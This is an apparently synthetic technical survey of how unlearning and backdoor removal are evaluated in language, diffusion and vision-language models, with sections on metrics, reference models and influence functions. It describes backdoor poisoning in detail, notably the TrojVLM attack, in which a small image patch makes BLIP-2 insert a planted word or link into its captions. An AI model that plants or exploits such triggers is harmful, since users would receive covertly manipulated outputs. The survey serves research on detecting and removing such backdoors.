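# Evaluating unlearning and backdoor removal in generative and multimodal models

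## Unlearning, poisoning and backdoors in generative models

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, without retraining it from scratch. Privacy law first motivated the subject. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws elsewhere, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, take this to cover the data's influence on trained models as well as the database entry. Copyright holders now make similar requests. Developers can also use unlearning when they discover after training that someone tampered with the data.

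Most early work dealt with classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. A generative model produces text or images, and almost any request to it has many acceptable answers, so it is much harder to tell whether an unlearning method has worked.

### Four kinds of model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Suppose a model gives "beach" a probability of 0.6 and "sand" 0.3 after "a dog runs on the". A program that always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) will write "beach" every time, so its output won't show that "sand" was also likely. A program that picks tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, will write "sand" about three times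 in ten. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the tokens before it.

Diffusion models generate images. During training, a program adds varying amounts of random noise to images, and the model learns to estimate that noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps until an image remains. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion also takes the prompt as input at every step, which steers the result. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt can produce many different images.

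CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matches images with text but doesn't generate either. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, or features. Training brings the features of an image and its own caption closer together and moves those of mismatched pairs apart. To label a photograph, a user compares its features with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and takes the best match. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) describes this as turning classification into retrieval.

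A vision-language model takes images and text as input and usually answers in text. BLIP-2, an open model that researchers often use for such experiments, connects an image encoder to a language model through a small adaptor. The adaptor condenses the image into 32 vectors and passes them to the language model, which processes them much like prompt tokens. The language model then writes a caption or answers a question about the image, one token at a time.

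### A captioning model with a planted phrase

Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *TrojVLM*, showed how to make BLIP-2 insert an attacker's chosen phrase into its captions. They took a small portion of the training pairs, each an image with its captions, and pasted a 20-by-20-pixel pattern onto every image, covering less than 0.8% of it. They also inserted the word "banana" at a random position in each caption. Then they trained the adaptor on these pairs mixed with the untouched ones, leaving the image encoder and the language model unchanged.

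The resulting model describes ordinary pictures normally. When a picture contains the patch, the model writes a sensible description that includes the word "banana". The attack works as well with a sentence or a web address as with a single word, so an attacker could use it to spread a message or a link.

Each altered pair is a poisoned example, a training example that somebody has changed or inserted to change the trained model's behaviour. The patch is the trigger, and the planted behaviour, which appears only when the trigger is in the input, is a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the same definition of a captioning backdoor, including the condition that the caption without the planted text should be as close as possible to the correct one. To meet this condition, Lyu and colleagues added a training term that rewards closeness in meaning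 to the correct caption. With the usual training objective alone, their model sometimes ignored the picture, repeated the planted text or produced nonsense such as "eating a spoon". Their attacker also controls the whole training run, and so has much more power than someone who can only leave pages for a web crawler to collect.

Suppose the developer discovers the tampering. The poisoned pairs become the forget set, the examples whose effect the developer wants to remove, and the untouched pairs form the retain set, whose effect should survive. The developer compares the unlearned model with a retrained reference, a model trained by the same recipe without the forget set. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) writes this reference as $A(D \setminus D_f)$, where $A$ is the training recipe, $D$ the full data and $D_f$ the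 forget set. Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give different models. Sarwar and colleagues therefore ask that the distribution of models produced by unlearning resemble the distribution produced by retraining.

The reference for the captioner is a model that never learned to connect the patch with bananas. It would describe what a patched picture shows, and it might correctly mention the small black square in the corner.

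In practice, a developer may have found only some of the poisoned pairs, and retraining a large model just to obtain a reference defeats the purpose of unlearning. Wang and colleagues describe two checks that researchers use instead. The first, membership inference, uses a model's behaviour, such as unusual confidence about an example, to estimate whether that example was in its training data. If the test still picks out the forget set after unlearning, some trace of it remains. For the second check, the tester plants a backdoor trigger in the examples before training, requests their removal afterwards and tries the trigger on the resulting model. A trigger that still works is strong evidence that unlearning failed. Wang and colleagues go too far in treating a trigger that no longer works as proof of success, because a method can break the link between patch and phrase while leaving in place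 everything else the model learned from those examples.

### How unlearning methods change a model

Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly a model's predictions fit the training examples. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, raises the loss on the forget set instead. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent alone soon reduces a language model's output to gibberish, because its updates on an example do not weaken once the model has forgotten it. To limit this damage, gradient difference also trains the model to lower the loss on the retain set. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, tested both methods on questions about invented authors. They found that methods with access to the retain set did better, though none of those they tried convincingly removed the model's knowledge of those authors.

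Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is the remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed for the collapse. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. NPO minimises the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

over the forget set, where $\beta$ is a setting that the developer chooses. Differentiating this gives the same push as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight of $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model loses the answer. With $\beta = 1$, for example, it is down to about 0.02 by the time the answer has become a hundred times less likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero the weight stays near 1, and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

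*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) contrasts NPO, which works on the model's output probabilities, with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on its internal representations. At a chosen layer, RMU pushes the representation of forget-set text towards a random vector. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains, it also keeps the representation of retain-set text close to that of a frozen copy of the original model.

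SCRUB trains a copy of the original model, the student, to match the original, the teacher, on the retain set and to diverge from it on the forget set. Sarwar and colleagues survey related methods in which the student, instead of diverging from the teacher, learns to match a safe target, such as an image model's prediction when it has no prompt.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) requires no further training. It estimates how important each weight is for the forget set and for the full training data, then shrinks the weights that are disproportionately important for the forget set.

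Random relabelling trains the model on the forget-set inputs with randomly chosen wrong labels. Text generation has no fixed list of labels, so the nearest equivalents that Zhang and colleagues mention replace the true answer with plausible invented information or "I don't know".

The gentlest option is to continue training on only the retained data, so that what the model learned from the rest fades. Sarwar and colleagues cite work that uses this clean fine-tuning to disrupt poisoned associations between images and text. However, the backdoored captioner already describes ordinary pictures well, so training it on more of them may do little to change how it captions pictures with the trigger patch.

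These methods are still commonly used. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on vision-language models, including five of these (gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU and SCRUB).

### Scoring a classifier, and what changes with a caption

Poisoning benchmarks for classifiers use simple counts. For example, a model might sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and have a backdoor that makes it answer "cat" whenever a photograph contains a patch. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test photographs that it labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of patched photographs of other animals that it labels "cat". Accuracy on the forget set is the share of forget-set examples for which its answer still matches the training label.

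After a good removal, clean accuracy should stay where it was. The attack success rate should fall, but only to the rate at which a model without the backdoor mistakes patched dogs for cats. The target for forget-set accuracy depends on what the forget set contains. If it contains poisoned examples, their labels are false, and the model's agreement with those labels should fall sharply. If it contains correctly labelled photographs that their owner has withdrawn, a model that never trained on them would still recognise most of the dogs. If that retrained model scores 92%, the unlearned model should also score 92%, and a score of 40% would mean that unlearning had damaged it.

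These measures all depend on each example having one correct label. Clean accuracy is the share of predictions that match the correct labels. Attack success rate requires the planted answer to be both unmistakable and wrong, as when a classifier outputs "cat" instead of "dog". Forget-set accuracy requires one recorded answer per example for comparison. Maini and colleagues observe that a generative model has no single correct answer, since the same fact can be phrased in many ways.

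A caption can also contain both the planted word and a correct description. Lyu and colleagues redefined "attack success rate" as the share of generated texts that contain the exact planted text. They assessed the quality of the rest with scores such as CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions people wrote for the same picture. On Flickr8k, a standard set of captioned photographs, a model without the backdoor scored 113.5. The "banana" model scored 116.9 on ordinary pictures and, with the planted word removed from its captions, 116.5 on patched ones. Its attack success rate was 0.976.

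Evaluating these attacks requires all the figures above. In the same study, Blended, an older attack from image research, reached an attack success rate of 1.000, but its captions for patched pictures scored 4.5 on CIDEr and had almost nothing to do with the pictures. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a clean performance of 118.7 for BLIP-2 with a Blended backdoor and 119.7 without one, again with complete attack success. The set-ups may differ in detail, but someone who looked only at the two classifier metrics, performance on clean inputs and attack success, would have taken Blended for a flawless attack.

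The same gap matters for removal. If an unlearning method stopped the captioner from writing "banana" but left it describing patched pictures at random, the attack success rate would be zero. Exact matching also counts a truthful caption of a fruit bowl as a success for the attacker if it mentions a banana, and it misses a planted sentence that is slightly reworded. Greedy decoding can completely hide a failure to unlearn. Maini and colleagues point out that a model may start to answer wrongly while still assigning the same probability as before to the answer it should have forgotten.

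A classifier's test set fixes the inputs, but Liu and colleagues argue that a generative model's forget set should consist of unwanted outputs, whatever prompt produces them. In their example, a language model trained on bank records should not reveal a customer's income, whether the prompt names the customer or asks for anyone's income. No tester can try every prompt, and Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Generative Model Unlearning* that performance on a fixed test set cannot show whether the unlearning succeeded.

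## Deciding what removal must achieve and what to compare it with

The term "unlearning" is used for three different requests. A photographer may ask a company to remove the influence of her 200 pictures from an image generator. A film studio may want the same generator to stop drawing one of its characters. The developer may discover that somebody planted a trigger in the training data and need to disable it. A model can meet one of these requests without meeting the others, so the evaluator has to know which request applies before choosing a measure.

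For the photographer, the retrained reference is the right comparison. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call her request untraining and repeat the formal condition that earlier work set for it. With $D$ and $A$ again standing for the full data and the training recipe, let $S$ be the forget set and $U$ the model that unlearning produces. For every set $R$ of models that chance may produce, the condition is

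$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U\in R]+\delta,$$

and the same must hold with $A(D\setminus S)$ and $U$ exchanged. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, for example, no set of models may be more than about a tenth likelier under one procedure than under the other.

As with the withdrawn dog photographs, the unlearned model may still do well on the subjects in the forget set. It has to lose only what it gained from training on her pictures in particular.

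The studio might hand over 50 pictures of the character, but it wants the model to lose everything it learned about the character, including from pictures that nobody listed. Triantafillou and colleagues reserve the word "unlearning" for this case. They write $S^{\text{full}}$ for all the training examples that show the concept, and their comparison model is $A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$, trained without any of them. They concede that a developer often can't specify $S^{\text{full}}$, and that a few examples don't define a concept uniquely. Fifty pictures of Spiderman could equally represent superheroes or men in red and blue costumes.

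Removing a planted trigger is like removing a concept in that the developer wants to remove the effect of every manipulated example but may have found only some of them. The comparison model is therefore one trained on none of those examples. But the studio is satisfied if the model no longer knows the concept, whereas a model with a disabled trigger should still give good answers to inputs that contain the trigger.

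| Request | Success condition | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the influence of given examples | The model behaves as if it had never trained on them, though it may know the same things from other data | Same recipe, without those examples |
| Remove a concept | The concept stops appearing, however users ask for it, and neighbouring concepts survive | Same recipe, without any example of the concept, together with a direct limit on outputs |
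| Disable a trigger | An input with the trigger gets the answer it would get without it | Same recipe, without any manipulated example, found or not |

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Concept removal needs the direct limit on outputs because even perfect retraining may not give the studio what it wants. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removal, which takes away the effect of particular training data on the model's parameters, from suppression, which keeps particular content out of the model's outputs. Researchers often conflate the two.

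Bogen and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can find a training example inside a model and delete it like a row in a database. A developer can only take the example out of the dataset and retrain, or approximate the result. This works for discrete items, such as an image file or a scientific paper, but not for patterns the model has learned from many items, such as what Spiderman looks like or how to synthesise a toxic molecule. Generative models are useful largely because they produce things that were not in their training data, so a developer could delete every copyrighted image of Spiderman and the model might still draw something very like him. For this reason, Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks when they write about retraining.

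Suppressing outputs with a filter may block most pictures of Spiderman, but the filter's designers can't anticipate every prompt or what people will do with the results. A filter also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it doesn't address a photographer's complaint that the company trained on her work. What the law requires in her case is unsettled. Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers and researchers still dispute whether the European right to erasure applies to trained models at all.

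The two papers therefore disagree about the studio's case. Under Triantafillou and colleagues' definition, a model that matches $A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$ has succeeded, even if that reference model still draws a passable Spiderman. Under Bogen and colleagues' account, the data has been removed but the output has not been suppressed. Their account is more useful for a copyright or safety complaint, where the harm lies in what the model produces. Triantafillou and colleagues' definition is the right one for a deletion request, but testing outputs alone can't establish that a model meets it.

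### Unlearning as a change in the output distribution

Feng and colleagues build their whole account of generative unlearning on the output side. They describe it as moving the model's output distribution away from a "target event" while disturbing the rest as little as possible. To specify a target event, the evaluator has to write down three things:

- the prompts that may bring the target out, including rewordings and other disguises;
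- the prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same;
- a criterion $h_T(x,y)$ that scores, from 0 to 1, how far the output $y$ to the prompt $x$ shows the target.

The target risk of a model with output distribution $Q$ is the average score over ordinary target prompts $\Pi_T$ and the outputs that the model gives to them:

$$R_T(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\Pi_T}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}\,[h_T(x,y)].$$

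The robust target risk, $R_T^{\text{rob}}$, is the highest value of this average across the listed disguises. Suppose a generator draws Spiderman in 2% of images when users name him and in 30% when they ask for "a masked hero who climbs walls and shoots webs". Its target risk is 0.02, but its robust target risk is at least 0.30.

Unlearning then becomes a constrained optimisation. Among the distributions that a given method can reach, the developer looks for the one that minimises

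$$D_{\text{ret}}(Q,P)+\lambda\,B_T(Q,P)+\mu\,C(Q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_T^{\text{rob}}(Q)\le\epsilon.$$

Here $P$ is the original model's output distribution and $D_{\text{ret}}$ measures how far unlearning has moved the model on ordinary prompts. $B_T$ measures the same on prompts close to the target, where damage is most likely. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations and Prospects of Machine Unlearning for Generative AI*, give the example of a model that gets worse at Monet's style when a developer removes Van Gogh's. $C$ is the cost of the method, and the developer chooses the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$.

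The scheme covers five kinds of target: particular items, identities, concepts or styles, relations between things, and behaviours. For a relation, the model should forget the link but not the things it connects. For example, it should forget that a certain person lives at a certain address without forgetting the person or the street. A backdoor fits best under behaviours, because the criterion has to be defined on the input and output together.

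This is a good way to make evaluators state what they are testing, and it doesn't require a retrained model. It leaves two questions open for backdoors. The first is how to set $\epsilon$, which, like the target for the attack success rate, should be the clean model's error rate rather than zero. The second is what the model should output once the backdoor is removed. A model that writes nonsense captions would meet the limit on target risk, and comparing the unlearned model with the original on patched pictures doesn't help, because the original's captions for those pictures are poisoned. The evaluator can instead compare the unlearned model's caption for a patched picture with the original model's caption for the same picture without the patch.

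### When the developer has found only some of the poisons

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied the developer who has found some manipulated data but not all of it. Let $S_m$ be all the manipulated examples and $S_f$ the ones the developer has identified. The identified fraction is

$$\gamma=\frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}.$$

Goel and colleagues write it as $\alpha$ and assume that $S_f$ is a random sample of $S_m$, as it would be if the developer had carefully inspected a random part of the dataset.

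They score a method on two accuracies. Corrected accuracy is the share of affected test inputs, such as images with the trigger, to which the model gives the true label. Replacing the planted label with another wrong label therefore doesn't raise the score. Retain accuracy is the share of all other test inputs that the model answers correctly. They compare both accuracies with those of a model trained without any of $S_m$, and a method is better if it comes close to them at a smaller $\gamma$.

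Their main experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. In one test they planted a BadNet backdoor, an early and simple kind. In 1% of the training images, they turned 0.3% of the pixels white near the bottom right corner and changed the label to class zero. In the other test, interclass confusion, they swapped the labels of half the images in each of two similar classes, so half the cats were labelled as dogs and vice versa. This manipulated 10% of the CIFAR-10 data, because smaller amounts had no clear effect on new images. They then varied $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 1 and compared five methods, including SSD and SCRUB.

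Retraining without the manipulated images the developer had identified left the backdoor in place, even when the developer had found 80% of them. Fine-tuning on the remaining data and SCRUB also did badly. SSD recovered corrected accuracy when only 10% of the manipulated images were identified, but it lowered retain accuracy by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, while the other methods changed it by less than a point. SSD did not help with interclass confusion.

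Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to where each manipulation sits in the model. With the backdoor, a few weights were around 800 times as important to the forget set as to the rest of the data. With the swapped labels, this ratio stayed below 200 for every weight, so SSD had no small group of weights to shrink. A method that removes a simple trigger may therefore be useless against a manipulation that spreads through the whole model.

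The backdoor test shows why retraining stops being the standard when the developer misses some of the poisons. In the test, one per cent of the 50,000 images, or 500, are poisoned. If the developer finds 400 of them, $\gamma$ is 0.8, and retraining uses the remaining 49,600 images, 100 of which still carry the trigger and the false label. Goel and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran the test with only 100 poisons from the start, so 100 are enough to plant the backdoor again. Whether 100 leftover poisons would do the same in a language model depends on how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in one.

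Suppose that, when shown the trigger, the retrained model gives the planted label 95% of the time, a model trained on only the 49,500 clean images gives it 1% of the time, and a model treated with an unlearning method gives it 2% of the time. The method's result is 1 point from the clean-data model's but 93 points from the retrained model's. If the retrained model were the reference, a method that did nothing at all would look excellent. Training the clean-data model requires identifying all 500 poisons, which a tester who planted them can do but a developer who has found only 400 in the wild can't.

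The clean-data model also has to be chosen carefully. In the interclass test on CIFAR-10, leaving out every manipulated image removes half of the cat and dog images. A model trained on the remaining data may be slightly worse at telling cats from dogs than one trained on the full set with corrected labels.

Accuracy on ordinary images can't replace this comparison. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025), which tries to undo the effect of poisoned data by subtracting a direction from a model's weights, reports results for the image encoder DINOv3 on CIFAR-10. The model trained with 2% poisoned data had a utility score of 95.8 and an attack success rate of 100%, while the clean reference had a utility score of 95.9 and an attack success rate of 0%. Further fine-tuning gave a utility score of 95.5 and left the attack success rate at 100%.

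### Tests on generative models

Goel and colleagues worked only with classifiers, but one of their side experiments suggests that generators may be harder. SCRUB did much better on a medical dataset with two classes than it had in the earlier experiments. It pushes the model away from the answer it learned, and when there are only two answers, pushing it away from the wrong one leads it to the right one. A captioner pushed away from "banana" could write almost anything else, so it would not necessarily produce the right caption.

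Later work on generative models covers parts of the question. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tests text summarisers with poisoned fine-tuning data, using influence scores to find the poisons and gradient ascent to unlearn them. Across nine models and six datasets, 92.6% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it recovered 85.3% of the models' original behaviour. It also measures how far the summarisers returned to rewording their sources as they had before the attack, and reports 92–96% recovery. These results are encouraging, but they don't add points to the curve that Goel and colleagues drew. The 92.6% is a precision, which depends on how many clean examples the detector flagged by mistake, while $\gamma$ depends on how many poisons it missed. Because detection and removal run together, the recovery figure does not isolate the effect of $\gamma$.

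*RapidUn* (2025) comes closer in design. It plants several families of text trigger in a language model's training data and samples the forget set from the poisoned examples, optionally balancing the sample so that each family is represented. It then tests triggers from those families and triggers that never appeared in training. A balanced sample is a generous assumption, because a real detector may find one family easily and miss another.

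Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, claim success in the corrective setting with only 10% of the corrupted data identified ($\gamma = 0.1$). Their method, RELOAD, uses a gradient saved at the end of training to find the weights that depend most on the forget set, resets those weights and fine-tunes on the retained data. They also apply it to a seven-billion-parameter language model, but there the task is to forget entities, which is the studio's request and not the developer's. The corrective claim deserves independent testing, because the retained data still holds nine tenths of the corruption, and fine-tuning on such data failed for Goel and colleagues.

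### Finding the missing poisons, or managing without them

A developer with an incomplete list can try to complete it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from a single test image that the model gets wrong because of the attack, and trace the error back to the training data. They use an influence function, which estimates how much each training example $z_i$ contributed to the model's prediction on a test example $z$:

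$$\text{Infl}(z_i,z)=-\nabla L(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i).$$

$L$ is the loss, $\nabla$ its gradient with respect to the weights, and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. On their own, these influence scores identify poisoned examples poorly. Li and colleagues therefore blur, rotate or recolour the test image, give it a random label and compute the scores again. This breaks the link between the trigger and the planted label, and the influence of poisoned examples drops sharply, while the influence of clean examples shows no consistent trend. They repeat this with many alterations and flag the examples whose influence drops nearly every time.

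Δ-Influence was tested on three attacks and two datasets. A case counted as a success if retraining without the flagged images brought the attack success rate below 5%. Δ-Influence succeeded in all six cases and the next best detectors in three, but it also flagged many clean images. For BadNet on CIFAR-10, it found 99.1% of the 500 poisons with a precision of 17.6%, so about 2,300 of the roughly 2,800 flagged images were clean. These false positives did little harm with retraining and fine-tuning, but SSD and SCRUB lost a lot of accuracy because they actively damage the model's performance on whatever they are set to forget.

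Removal can succeed even when the identified fraction $\gamma$ is small. Witches' Brew is an attack that adds faint patterns to images and leaves their labels correct. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of its poisons, about 97 of 500, yet removing the flagged images cut the attack's success to zero. When Li and colleagues removed the other 403 poisons instead, the attack still worked every time. The comparison is not quite even, since the flagged set also contained well over 2,000 clean images. Still, it strongly suggests that a few poisons caused nearly all of the attack's effect, and that $\gamma$ is of little use to an evaluator unless the identified poisons are a random sample. With frequency triggers, which spread a faint pattern over the whole image, the developer had to find nearly all the poisons, so Li and colleagues recommend these triggers as the harder test.

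The alternative is to accept that the list of identified poisons is incomplete. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) keeps the basic idea of SSD but changes how it estimates each weight's importance, so that fewer weights look important by accident. It also changes the stopping rule, ending removal when the model's agreement with the planted labels of the identified poisons has fallen to a fifth of its original level. It does not aim for zero because some images with the trigger really do belong to the planted class. The usual rule, which is to stop when accuracy on the retained data falls, can mislead here because that data still contains poisons. As the model starts to label them correctly, its predictions stop matching their false labels and its measured accuracy drops.

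Schoepf and colleagues repeated Goel and colleagues' backdoor tests with 100, 500 and 1,000 poisoned images, and added a case in which the developer knows of only one. They report how much of the poison each method "healed" relative to retraining without any poison. Poison counts as healed when the model gives triggered images their true labels.

| Method | Healed, 10–100% of poisons known | Change in ordinary accuracy | Healed, one poison known |
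|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.2% | 0.0 points | 18.2% |
| Retraining without the known poisons | 40.7% | 0.0 points | 19.5% |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.7 points | 18.2% |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 points | 68.0% |

The untreated model in the top row already scores 18.2%, so retraining gained only about 22 points, and SSD gained nothing from a single known poison. Potion scored 68.0%, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points between settings. It also worked on a different type of image classifier and on two further triggers. But like Δ-Influence, it assumes that each example has one recorded label, which the model either gives or does not. To use Potion's stopping rule on a captioner, a developer would have to count how often the planted phrase appears, and would face the difficulties of matching text.

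### When nobody can train the reference

Retraining a large generative model is too expensive for most purposes, and Zhou and colleagues add that the original data may be confidential, scattered among several owners or lost. The developer then has to use weaker evidence to show that removal worked, and how to do so depends on the request.

If the data entered during fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the saved base model and repeat only that stage without that data. This gives a true reference with far less compute than full retraining, but it does not help with anything the model learned in pre-training.

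Where that is impossible, the developer can test removal on a smaller model of the same kind. This involves planting similar poisons, training a clean-data model, hiding some of the poisons from the unlearning method and testing the method at several values of $\gamma$. This is a sensible way to choose a method and its settings, but the results may not carry over exactly to the larger model. Schoepf and colleagues found that SSD and related methods worked better and more consistently on the larger of their two original networks.

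When removing a trigger, the developer should also hold out some of the poisons already found. A developer who has found 400 might unlearn with 300 and test on the other 100, as well as on new inputs with the same trigger. Goel and colleagues advise checking training examples and new inputs separately. In their smallest interclass tests, the models did well on new images but kept giving false labels to the manipulated training images. The developer should then compare the unlearned model's answer to each triggered input with the original model's answer to the same input without the trigger. If the unlearned model passes, the developer can say that this trigger no longer works on inputs like these, but the model could still respond to a second trigger that appears in none of the 400 poisons.

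When the goal is to remove a concept, the developer can measure the robust target risk and the damage to neighbouring concepts without a retrained model. The developer should publish the prompts and disguises used in the test, because the result holds only for those.

The photographer's request is the hardest to support in this way. The model can behave well on any number of prompts and still retain what it learned from her pictures. Membership inference can reveal a failure, and the developer can make it more informative by comparing her pictures with similar ones that were never in the training data. To promise more, a company has to plan for deletion before training. Bogen and colleagues describe training procedures that limit how much of the model a deletion affects, so that the developer can retrain only the affected part and keep the same guarantee as full retraining.

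## How one training example changes what a model generates

A deletion request may cover a single photograph, while a backdoor usually depends on many poisoned examples. In both cases the evaluator first needs to know how much the examples changed the model. If a photograph had almost no effect on what the model generates, finding no trace of it after unlearning is little evidence that the unlearning worked, because the same test would have found no trace beforehand.

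### The leave-one-out effect and its approximation

The most direct way to find the effect of one example is to train the model twice, with and without it. The evaluator first chooses a measurement $m$, which can be any number that describes a trained model. For the backdoored captioner, $m$ could be the probability that it writes "banana" for one particular patched picture. With $A$ again standing for the training recipe and $D$ for the full data, the leave-one-out effect of an example $z$ is

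$$\text{Inf}(z)=m(A(D))-m(A(D\setminus z)).$$

If the probability of "banana" is 0.98 with the training example and 0.95 without it, the example's effect is 0.03. A group effect is the same difference when several examples are removed together, and it can be very different from the sum of their individual effects.

Measuring the effect of every example in a dataset of a million would take a million extra training runs. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate it from one trained model instead. The method reduces the example's weight in the training loss very slightly, works out how far the best model weights would move in response, and scales the result up to complete removal. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, set out the derivation. For $N$ training examples it gives

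$$\text{Inf}(z)\approx-\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla \ell_z.$$

- $\nabla \ell_z$ is the gradient of the example's own loss. Training on the example pushes the weights against this gradient, so removing the example lets them move back along it.
- $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights leave their trained values. Its inverse makes the predicted movement small in directions where the data holds the weights firmly in place, and large in directions where it does not.
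- $\nabla m$ describes how much the measurement changes as the weights move.
- $1/N$ is the example's share of the average loss.

When $m$ is the loss on a test example, this is the score that Δ-Influence uses to find poisons, apart from the factor $1/N$.

The formula is almost exact in simple cases. Suppose the model is a single number, fitted to 100 data points by minimising half the squared error, so training returns their average. The average is 5, and one of the points is 15. If $m$ is the fitted number, then $\nabla m=1$, $H=1$ and $\nabla\ell_z=5-15=-10$, so the predicted effect is $10/100=0.1$. The other 99 points average $485/99$, or about 4.899, so the true effect is 0.101.

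The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it, neither of which is generally true of neural networks. Unrolled differentiation avoids both assumptions by tracing the example's effect through every step of the training run. It takes more computation but tends to be more accurate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the two methods' estimates converge as training continues, under weaker conditions than a single lowest point and ignoring directions in which the loss is flat. On a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the estimates reached about 90% late in training. This helps explain why influence functions work on neural networks, but developers often stop training large models well before the loss levels off.

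### When training noise hides the example

The difference between one model trained with a photograph and one trained without it may be almost entirely due to chance in training. Suppose the log-probability of a caption varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing the photograph lowers its average by 0.001. For that shift to be twice the standard error of the comparison, an evaluator would need to train 80,000 models with the photograph and 80,000 without it.

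Some earlier researchers found that influence functions predicted leave-one-out retraining badly and blamed the method. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the correlation should be low whenever the noise is much larger than the effect, even if the method predicts the average change correctly. They therefore compare distributions over trained models. Let $\mu_D$ be the distribution of models that training on $D$ can produce, and $m_\#\mu_D$ the distribution of the measurement across those models. The distributional influence of $z$ is

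$$\text{DistInf}(z)=\Delta\!\left(m_\#\mu_D\,\|\,m_\#\mu_{D\setminus z}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever measure of difference the evaluator chooses. If $\Delta$ is the difference in means, the result is the average leave-one-out effect. It can also be the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

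The choice of influence measure can change which example looks most important. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, but a different point had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing that second point moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. On handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found training images whose removal was predicted to change the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed this.

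Because training is random, it can produce many different generative models, each with its own output distribution. The measurement $m$ must reduce this distribution to a simpler quantity, such as the probability of "banana" for a patched picture. Averaging that quantity over models can be misleading. When a dataset holds barely enough poisons to plant a backdoor, some of the trained models may learn it completely and others not at all, so an average attack success rate of 50% would not match any of them.

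Like the formal condition for a deletion request, distributional influence compares distributions over trained models, but it covers only the chosen measurement rather than every possible difference between the models. For example, two sets of captioners could agree perfectly on "banana" and still differ in how they describe the photographer's pictures. The method also starts from a collection of trained models, which the developer of a large generator rarely has. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested it on small regression models and digit classifiers, and propose using influence functions to extend it to diffusion and language models.

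### What one specific model would have done

A developer who receives a complaint has usually released one model and wants to know what the example did to that model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, explain why most attribution methods cannot answer this. If $f$ is the measurement after retraining and $\hat f$ is a method's prediction of it, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\text{Var}(f).$$

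A better method can reduce the first term to zero. The variance comes from chance in training, so no method that uses only the data can reduce it. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the variance by fixing every source of randomness, including the initial weights and the order of the data. The same data then always produces the same model, so there is only one model that training without $z$ would have produced.

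MAGIC gives every training example a weight $w_i$, where 1 means that the example is in the data and 0 means that it is not. Starting from the finished model, it works backwards through every training step to compute exactly how the measurement responds to a small change in each weight. It then extends that response in a straight line:

$$\hat f(w)=f(\mathbf 1)+\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i-1).$$

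Removing example $i$ sets $w_i$ to 0, so the predicted change in the measurement is $-\partial f/\partial w_i$.

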